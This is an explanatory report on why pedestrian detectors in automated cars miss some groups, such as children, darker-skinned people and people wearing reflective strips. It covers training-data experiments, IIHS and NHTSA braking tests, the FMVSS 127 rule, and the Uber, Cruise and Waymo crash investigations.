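Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of which involved pedestrians. For a model that sorted pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they travel by air or land, p was about 0.5, and examples from the other group barely helped. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, p was only 0.2, so halving the group's own term would take 32 times as many examples from that group. Rolf and colleagues warn against interpreting the exact values too closely, because quite different values can fit the same data.

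The formula also has a surprising consequence for the overall error rate. If two groups have the same σ, the mix of training data that minimises the average error across the whole population gives the smaller group more than its natural share. The reason is that errors fall fastest when a group has few examples. The best share for each group is proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1 ÷ (p + 1))

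If children are 3% of the people on the street and p is 0.5, total misses are lowest when children make up about 9% of the training examples. A developer who cares only about that total, and gives children no special priority, would still have a reason to include them at three times their share of the street population. If children are also harder to learn, with a σ² twice that of adults, the best share rises to about 13.5%.

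### Changing the weights

Wilson and colleagues directly tested the loss weights. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, raised the weight on darker-skinned people in steps, and repeated each training run ten times. The table gives average precision at 75% overlap (AP75).

| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
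| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight improved the results by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and 3.6 points for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed by only 1.2 points, about as much as random variation between training runs would produce. The gains within each group are clearly larger than that variation.

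If the low weight of darker-skinned people in training had been the main cause, raising it should have nearly closed the gap. The training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so a weight of 3 gave the two groups almost equal influence, and a weight of 10 gave darker-skinned people nearly three times as much. At a weight of 10, the gap was still 5.8 points. The original gap may also have been due to chance, because the test set was small, in which case no change to the training could have revealed its cause.

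Why lighter-skinned people also gained is unclear. The higher weight may have made people in general count for more relative to the background. The experiment changed the weights only in the detector's second stage, which classifies the regions that the first stage proposes and refines their boxes. If the first stage overlooks a person, a higher weight in the second does little to help.

Still, the experiment shows that a higher weight on one group need not hurt the other, though it doesn't show what a higher weight would do for children, who are much rarer in these images. To give 3% of the people as much total influence as the other 97%, developers would need a weight of about 32 on each child's box. The colour of one child's coat would then influence the model as much as the coats of 32 adults. Rolf and colleagues explain that such large weights make the results less stable. In their experiments,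 weighting helped most when a group was very rare, but it helped less than a better mix of training data, and it made predictions on book reviews worse.

Developers can give a group a weight above 1 without valuing it more than others. If children are 3% of the people in the images but 8% of the people the car will meet near schools, a weight of 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, only corrects for where the cameras recorded. A higher weight gives children priority, and developers should say so.

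### Changing the mix of images

Training on more images of a group does not always reduce a model's errors on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned a task and trained them further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on images of them. But a model that classified skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from that source.

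Alloula and colleagues found that three common explanations did not consistently account for this difference: how rare the group was in the original data, how badly the model did on the group at first, and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed. They propose that balance matters when the original model has different internal representations of the two groups. A model that processes children much as it processes small adults would then learn most of what it needs to detect children from pictures of adults, but one that processes wheelchair users quite differently from people on foot would need pictures of wheelchair users. The study used medical images, coloured digits and online comments, so this prediction about pedestrians is untested.

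For pedestrians, the most relevant evidence comes from *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021) and *Age Should Not Matter*, a 2022 paper from the same project. They used self-training, in which an existing detector labels new images and developers then train a detector on those labels. This produced 9.7 million boxes in 3.5 million images, far more than would be practical to draw by hand. The miss rate fell by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people.

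All three groups gained, but adults gained most, so a huge increase in data did not favour the groups the project meant to help. The method may be part of the reason, because a detector that often misses children will also fail to label many of them in the new images, and the next detector will learn from those omissions. The figures are the best improvements for each group, so they may come from different versions of the detector and cannot show exactly how the gaps changed.

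Training on more relevant images can also narrow some gaps and widen others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv12 detector further on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.25, the extra misses associated with a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 points to 20.9. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, which a developer who checked only the ankle results would not have seen.

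### Small, dark and foggy images

Detectors probably miss children partly because children appear small in images, and small figures are common in street images. In the Caltech pedestrian dataset, 69% of people are between 30 and 80 pixels tall, and another 15% are shorter. Many detectors reduce an image's resolution as they process it. If each cell of the reduced image covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original, an adult 64 pixels tall spans four cells, and a child 42 pixels tall spans fewer than three.

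To find out how much of a gap comes from size, testers can compare people of similar height in the image. These figures are invented:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Share under 80 pixels tall | 10% | 70% |
| Miss rate under 80 pixels | 20% | 22% |
| Miss rate at 80 pixels or more | 3% | 4% |
| Overall miss rate | 4.7% | 16.6% |

If the children had the same mix of heights in pixels as the adults, the detector would miss 5.8% of them, so size in the image accounts for 10.8 of the 11.9 percentage points between the groups. Knowing this helps developers choose a remedy, but it does not make the gap less dangerous. Matching people by height in pixels compares a child with an adult who is further away, while on the road the two may be the same distance from the car.

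Size does not explain every gap, since the posture gaps in the audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues persisted among people who appeared large.

Simulators make such comparisons easier because researchers can change one feature of a scene at a time. Pathiraja and colleagues used Carla, an open-source driving simulator, to test DETR, a transformer-based detector. They used ten pedestrian figures that differed in sex, body size and skin tone. In each run, they filled a town with copies of one figure, set the fog to one of five levels, and collected about 1,000 images.

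The detector did worse on small bodies, including children. The table shows the largest difference in average recall between figures of different body size or gender. Average recall is the share of people the detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how closely its box must fit the person.

| Fog | Largest gap by body size | Largest gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 points | 4.71 points |
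| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

The gaps mostly shrank as the fog thickened, but this was levelling down, because the detector found fewer people of every size. When Pathiraja and colleagues grouped the results by distance, the difference in confidence scores between body sizes disappeared for people close to the car. This fits the idea that distant children are hard to detect mainly because they occupy so few pixels.

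Poor image quality can harm one group more than another even when it affects images of both equally. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives an example in which two groups have the same amount of random error in their measurements. The error pulls predictions towards the population average, which is closer to the larger group, so predictions for the smaller group become less accurate. A detector trained on blurred images might similarly rely too much on what a typical pedestrian looks like.

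The skin-tone results depended heavily on the choice of images. Pathiraja and colleagues also tested the detector on real photographs, which they darkened artificially. Across the full set, it generally found lighter-skinned people more often, but it found darker-skinned people more often in photographs where everyone had the same skin-tone label. The team suspects that the other people in a picture affect the result. Skin tone made little difference in the simulator, but this is weak evidence because each skin tone had only one figure, with little more than the face and hands uncovered.

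A different sensor may supply information that a camera image lacks. *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images* compares two identical Faster R-CNN models, one trained on colour images and the other on thermal images, which record heat. At night, the colour model had a miss rate of 80.56% and the thermal model 44.88%, averaged over several false-alarm levels. A thermal sensor can therefore reduce errors in the dark, but the test did not separate children from adults, so it does not show whether the sensor narrows the gap between them.

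### Smaller models

A car's computer has limited processing power, so engineers often compress a detector by removing some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. This could increase errors most for small groups. If a connection matters only for recognising wheelchairs, removing it hardly changes the average error, so an engineer who checks only the average would see no reason to keep it.

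The closest comparison in these experiments shows no sign of such an effect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested a small and a large version of YOLOv12, which missed 19.8% and 18.9% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25. The gap between people with their legs together and apart was 11.4 points for the small version and 12.1 for the large one. But the test is indirect, because the small version is a separate design rather than a compressed copy, and both postures are common. Results could differ for rare groups, so developers should repeat the group tests on the exact version that will run in the car.

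### Which gaps more data would close

More images should help most when a group is rare, looks different from other pedestrians and is clearly visible. Wheelchair users are a good candidate. If a detector has seen only a few dozen of them, several thousand varied examples could make a large difference. More images of the same few people would help much less, which is also a problem for synthetic images. Carla has only about 50 pedestrian figures, so a million images from it would show many streets and viewpoints but very few different bodies.

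The gap between children and adults probably has several causes. More training pictures of children should reduce it, especially if annotators label them carefully, but a distant child will still occupy too few pixels to detect reliably. Reducing that part of the gap requires a sharper camera, another sensor or a lower speed. For detecting people in the dark, the priority should be a sensor that works in the dark. More data will not fix a gap that comes from missing labels, an unsuitable threshold or compression unless developers also correct the cause.

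Developers can run a pilot before they pay to collect a large dataset. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They fitted their formula to the pilot data and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either an equal mix or the natural one, without raising the overall error. But the chosen mix varied widely between pilots. Across ten pilots, the share chosen for one genre in a training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A company that used one small pilot to decide how much footage of children to collect could easily collect far too little.

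## Track tests of cars on sale and the dummies they use

An audit of street photographs tests a detector, while a track test covers a whole car that people can buy, from its sensors to its brakes. Most such tests involving people concern pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself for a person ahead. The car approaches a dummy at a set speed, and nobody touches the brake pedal. The dummy either stands in the lane or moves along or across it on a motorised carrier. Testers control the light, the dummy's clothes and the point on the car's front that would hit it. They record whether the car hit the dummy and how much it had slowed by then:

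speed reduction = (speed when automatic braking began − speed at impact) ÷ speed when automatic braking began

Any speed reduction below 100% means the car hit the dummy. A car that slows by 30% from 40 km/h hits it at 28 km/h, and one that slows by 84% hits it at about 6 km/h.

### Reflective clothing at night

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from 2023 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark, mostly with low beams, while an adult dummy crossed from either side. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or white clothes. The crossing had no street lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that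 federal guidance recommends.

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%, which was a single trial. These rates depend on the mix of clothes and lighting that the researchers chose, so they do not predict how often the cars would hit people on ordinary roads. The comparisons between outfits are more informative. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low beams:

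| Car | Street lighting | Black | Black with strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. With street lighting at 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black clothes, but not at all when the same clothes had strips on them. The Subaru stopped in time for every outfit, except in one run with the strips, so the technology of 2023 was capable of the task.

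Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips because they stand in or near traffic. The strips help human drivers, who quickly recognise a person from the way the joints move. Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips had the opposite effect on two of the cars, but suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape. Road workers can't tell which kind of car is approaching, and without the strips they would be harder for human drivers to see.

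Kidd and Spivey ran only two or three trials in most conditions and did no significance tests. Each car had about a dozen runs with the strips. If a car had a one-in-four chance of slowing in each run, it would fail a dozen times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the weakness in these two cars is probably real. It is unknown how many other models share it. Real safety clothing also usually has its strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might keep the body's outline visible.

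The motoring organisation AAA tested how cars respond to the high-visibility clothing that American roadside assistance crews wear. According to *AAA*, an article in the AASHTO Journal, a publication for state transport officials, the organisation drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy by day and at night. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Passing vehicles killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year from 2020 to 2024.

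AAA also found that cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time tests, up from none in 2019. The 60% is an average over four cars, so every car may fail fairly often, or some may nearly always stop while others hardly ever do. The AASHTO Journal concludes that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, but a track test cannot establish this.

### Comparing track tests with photographs

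A track test uses the manufacturer's own detector, threshold and sensors, which outside auditors who work from photographs can't obtain. It also measures whether the car stops in time, which is the outcome that matters to a pedestrian.

Testers can also change one thing at a time. Comparing the Mazda's response to black clothes with and without reflective strips is close to a paired test, which presents the same case twice with only a personal characteristic changed. In street photographs, people wearing reflective strips probably differ from other pedestrians in many ways, such as standing beside roadworks more often.

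But a track test covers very few people. The audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues included nearly 200,000 pedestrians, while all 167 IIHS trials used one adult dummy. Testers could need about 50 runs with each dummy to detect even a 20-percentage-point gap between an adult and a child. Photographs are therefore better for finding out which people a detector tends to miss, and track tests are better for checking whether a finished car has the same weakness.

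Track tests also show little about why a car fails. The Honda may have failed to detect the dummy with strips, given it too low a score, or lost track of it. Each fault would need a different repair, and someone with access to the car's internal data could tell which one occurred.

### The standard adult and the standard child

The choice of test dummy determines which bodies a car must recognise. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, makes much of that choice. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, issued in 2024, will require nearly all new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA explains its choices in the preamble to the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

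The rule uses two dummies, a man of average size and a child of six or seven. Both wear a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes. Their legs move when they walk but their arms do not, and they reflect radar roughly as a person would. Many organisations asked for a wider range of people:

| Request | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|
| A dummy of a small adult woman | It knew of no specification for one |
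| Dummies with wheelchairs, walkers, scooters or canes | These need more development and testing |
| The child dummy in every test | It lacked the research to expand the child dummy's use |
| Other clothes | It lacked the knowledge to specify them objectively |
| Dummies that give off body heat, for thermal cameras | It lacked the research to develop a test |
| Cyclists | The design of the bicycle dummies had affected the cars' behaviour in early tests |

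These reasons are serious because a legal standard has to give the same result whenever anyone repeats the test, and a car that would stop for a real wheelchair user might fail if the dummy is a poor imitation. But without an agreed dummy, nobody tests cars on wheelchair users in a standard way, which makes it difficult to show that a dummy is needed. The main image audits also leave out wheelchair users, so neither method currently checks how well cars detect them.

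NHTSA concluded that the two dummies represent pedestrians in crashes reasonably well, citing a comment from IIHS that there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy. The clothing study, published after the rule, weakens this reassurance, at least for clothes. IIHS had previously given the Forester its highest night-time rating, "superior", and the CR-V an "advanced" rating, in tests where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. A buyer could not have learned from those ratings that the CR-V might fail to respond to someone in reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend testing with more varied clothes. NHTSA itself says that carmakers design their systems to meet the thresholds testers set.

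There is less evidence about children. Neither the IIHS clothing study nor AAA's tests used a child dummy. The ordinary IIHS ratings do include one. NHTSA reports that 33 of 194 systems from 2023 avoided the dummy in every daytime test, but this total does not show whether the failures involved the child or the adult. To measure a gap between the two, testers would have to send both dummies across the same road at the same speed in the same clothes. If the child ran out from behind a parked car while the adult crossed an open road, the parked car could account for the whole difference.

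NHTSA went further on skin tone than on clothes. It took a colour specification, ranging from very dark to very light skin, from a standard for cyclist dummies. However, it announced no paired test with a dark and a light dummy, and the standard clothes cover almost everything except the face and hands. It also noted that commenters had supplied no data showing that current systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones.

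In July 2026 the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) asked for tests on a broader range of skin tones in a different NHTSA programme, the consumer ratings. NACTO (2026) was commenting on a proposal to rate automatic braking in reverse, using dummies of an adult and a two-year-old. Its letter cites the 2019 audit by Wilson and colleagues for the claim that autonomous vehicles do not "see" darker skin as well as lighter skin. This is weak support, since the audit's main gap disappeared in a larger sample and it tested research detectors on images of the road ahead. The request is still reasonable, because running the reversing test with a light and a dark dummy would add little to its cost and would show directly whether cars on sale detect both equally well. If a car detects people behind it by radar, which does not register colour, the two results should be the same.

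### How dark, and how many runs

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and at most 0.2 lux for dark tests. Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. They do not test in rain or fog, or while driving towards a low sun.

A Hyundai technical centre objected that 0.2 lux is unlike a city street at night, and that 82% of pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas. NHTSA replied that a car able to stop in the worst light should also stop under street lamps. The IIHS results mostly fit this reasoning, with exceptions such as the Honda, which slowed by 95% for a dummy in white under 10 lux but by only 62% under 20 lux. With so few trials this could be chance, and Kidd and Spivey found no evidence overall that street lighting makes the systems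 worse.

NHTSA's dark crossing tests are easier than the IIHS study's in one respect, because they give the car more time to detect the dummy. The dummy would be halfway across the front of the car at impact, rather than a quarter of the way across as in the IIHS study. Safety advocates asked NHTSA to use the quarter-way test in the dark too, but the agency considered it impracticable at the speeds that matter most.

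NHTSA tried its dark tests on six cars from 2023. The table shows how many met the requirements.

| Dummy's movement | High beams | Low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing still | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Moving along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

At least one car met every pedestrian requirement, so NHTSA judged the standard achievable. The standard requires a car to avoid touching the dummy in every run. Many companies wanted a more forgiving rule, such as five successes in seven runs. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass under that rule about 85% of the time, but would avoid contact in all seven runs only 21% of the time. NHTSA considered it unacceptable to permit failures on a dry track with clean sensors, where conditions are better than on most roads.

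### The dispute over needless braking

Carmakers warned that the no-contact requirement would cause false alarms, because a car that must avoid touching the dummy has to start braking earlier, on weaker evidence. Honda wrote that current systems would have to brake with "significantly reduced recognition reliability" at the higher speeds. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, proposed forbidding contact only at speeds up to 30 km/h. Above that, its proposal would allow a car to hit the dummy at up to 25 km/h, which the Alliance said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%.

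A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17.4 metres to stop, but only about 14.4 to slow to 25 km/h. The Alliance's limit would therefore let it wait another 3 metres, or 0.18 seconds, before braking. At ten frames a second, the detector would get one or two more frames, which might be enough to distinguish a shadow from a person. But the car would hit some people at 25 km/h whom a stricter system would have spared. An average injury risk may also understate the risk to a frail pedestrian or to someone in front of a tall pickup truck.

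NHTSA rejected the trade-off, saying that hitting a person "is not acceptable at any speed under any conditions". It said that well-designed systems should not brake falsely, and that companies with poor systems should improve their sensors and software rather than ask for a lower standard. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. But NHTSA's main evidence was that some cars already avoided the dummies, which does not show how often those cars brake unnecessarily on ordinary roads.

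The rule includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. Automatic braking may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The testing organisation Consumer Reports wanted no false braking at all, but NHTSA replied that smaller amounts are hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

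Suppliers and carmakers objected that two false-alarm tests cannot represent real driving, and one suppliers' group said companies could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA agreed that its tests were far from comprehensive and called them a minimum. Neither false-alarm test includes an object that a car might mistake for a person, such as a signpost or a bin. A carmaker could therefore lower the threshold for detecting pedestrians until its car passed every dummy test, and the false-alarm tests might not reveal the extra needless braking. The rule pushes carmakers to give more weight to avoiding missed pedestrians, but mostly leaves them to limit false braking themselves, with the risk of a recall if it becomes a safety defect.

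NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Some safety groups and suppliers supported this, but Volkswagen argued that judging whether an activation was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars could not store. NHTSA left this requirement out of the rule and said it would monitor complaints.

The rule's cost summary lists $354 million for each model year, all for software and sensors, and omits needless braking. The estimated benefit is $9.19 billion, including 362 lives saved, 238 of them by pedestrian braking. NHTSA values each death at $11.9 million, so needless braking would have to do as much harm as about 740 deaths to cancel out the benefit left after these costs. That seems unlikely, so the omission does little to weaken the case for the rule as a whole. It matters more for the strictest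 requirements, such as avoiding all contact at high speed in the dark, because these may add less benefit and more false alarms.

### The rule in late 2026

In November 2024 NHTSA answered formal requests to reconsider the rule. It corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian and made other small changes, but refused the remaining requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month at the government's request, while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

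On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change, although its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and in preliminary tests 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had cited rapid improvement between 2020 and 2023 models as evidence that carmakers could comply.

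Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Having some form of automatic braking doesn't mean a car could pass the stricter tests. By NHTSA's 2024 estimate, two model years without the standard would mean about 720 more deaths over the lifetime of the cars. The real number would probably be lower, because some carmakers will install compliant systems early. In its proposal, NHTSA also asks the public for performance data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which were missing from the 2024 dispute.

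## Crash investigations, company records and crash statistics

Track tests show how a car responds to a dummy in situations that testers chose, while crash investigations, leaked company documents and crash statistics concern real people. An investigation can reconstruct a failure to a tenth of a second, but only for a single crash. Statistics cover hundreds of millions of miles but contain little information about who was hit.

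### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo SUV was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's internal data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software interpreted Herzberg as the car approached.

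| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
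| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her past positions, so she appeared stationary to it. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that she would travel along the lane, although she was walking across it.

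The software assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from Herzberg's speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt increase in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

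The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing only the delay would have left an impact speed of about 50 km/h. The earlier errors mattered more, because 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits.

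### What Uber chose and what it overlooked

The one-second delay was a deliberate trade-off. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when there was no danger. The delay also meant that the car would brake later for a real person. Like a threshold, the delay implies a relative weighting of misses and false alarms.

The trade-off could be defended only if the operator was watching the road, but she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that Uber could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did, and that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

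Uber also decided that the car should not brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. This decision is harder to justify as protection against false alarms, because by then the software had spent a second checking the hazard. Hard braking would still have made the impact less severe.

A third decision was to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

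The treatment of people outside crosswalks looks like an omission. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the agency mentions no benefit to Uber from leaving them out. But the risk was foreseeable. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, though signs prohibited crossing there. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing illegally, and the NTSB lists this and her drug use among the factors in the crash. Still, engineers can expect some people to cross where they shouldn't.

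The rule for discarding an object's past positions is harder to classify as deliberate or accidental. Somebody wrote it, but probably without imagining that the system would keep reclassifying an object until it was too late to avoid a crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to brake hard even if braking could only soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Although this is Uber's own claim, the distances make it credible that better software could have stopped the car with the same sensors.

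### What Cruise knew about children

Staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had recorded a weakness while its cars were on the road, whereas the NTSB identified what the developers in the Tempe case had overlooked only after the crash. In November 2023 The Intercept reported that, according to internal safety documents, Cruise lacked software that could identify small road users, such as children, with high precision. Cruise also acknowledged in the documents that its cars had encountered so few children that it had little data from which to estimate the risk. After one simulation, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In a separate test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its side mirror at 45 km/h.

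Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them. It estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles, and said it had since lowered that risk and that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. It acknowledged that in simulations its cars had sometimes temporarily lost track of children at the roadside, but said it had fixed the problem.

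The absence of collisions only weakly supports such a low estimate. Even if the true rate were thirty times as high, a fleet would have about a 60% chance of driving 5 million miles without hitting a child. The estimate must have depended heavily on simulation, because the cars had encountered so few children. The published extracts, however, give no miss rate for children or adults, so they cannot show how large the gap was. They do show that Cruise had foreseen a problem and so owed the public a justification for operating the cars before solving it.

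Regulators had little data of their own to check with. NHTSA was investigating Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians at the time, and wrote in its first report that the total number of relevant incidents was unknown. One reason, according to emails 404 Media obtained from the San Francisco mayor's office, was that people had no easy way to tell NHTSA about dangerous driving by an autonomous vehicle.

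### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping off their children. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), preliminary findings from March, describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 27 km/h.

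Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to less than 9.5 km/h before contact, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo also said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h (Wessling, 2026, *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*). If the car and the human braked equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the human would have begun to brake about 0.3 seconds later, which is plausible for someone surprised by a running child.

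But the comparison assumes that the hypothetical human driver starts at the same speed as the car. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. Five days after the collision, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had taken appropriate care given the time, the place and the young pedestrians nearby.

The car could have avoided hitting the girl if it had been travelling slightly slower. A car braking at a constant rate over a given distance loses the same amount of squared speed whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 27 to 9.5 km/h, a loss of 27² − 9.5², or about 640. A car starting at 24 km/h would have had to lose only 24², or 576, to stop, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped it just short of the girl. This calculation is only a guide because the margin is narrow and Waymo's speeds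 are approximate.

The school zone, which has a speed limit of 24 km/h (15 mph), ended about 12 metres before the point where the car hit the girl. The limit at that point was 40 km/h. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, because a car at 27 km/h covers 12 metres in 1.6 seconds, but the NTSB's preliminary findings do not give the car's speed inside the zone.

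By September 2026 the NTSB had not named a probable cause, and NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November NHTSA began a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Waymo had already issued a software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, though Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

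If Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision is right, its detector worked correctly. Children can face more danger than adults even from a car that detects both equally well, because they are more likely to run out from behind something. A car that slows down only for people it has already detected therefore protects children less than adults, and an audit of miss rates would not reveal the difference.

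### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures on pedestrian injuries. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. At the average rate for human drivers in the same areas, there would have been 93 such crashes, so Waymo's rate was 93% lower. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is about 84% to 97%, if the human rate is taken as exact.

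But the human rate is an estimate. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction 89%, so the conclusion does not depend on the adjustment.

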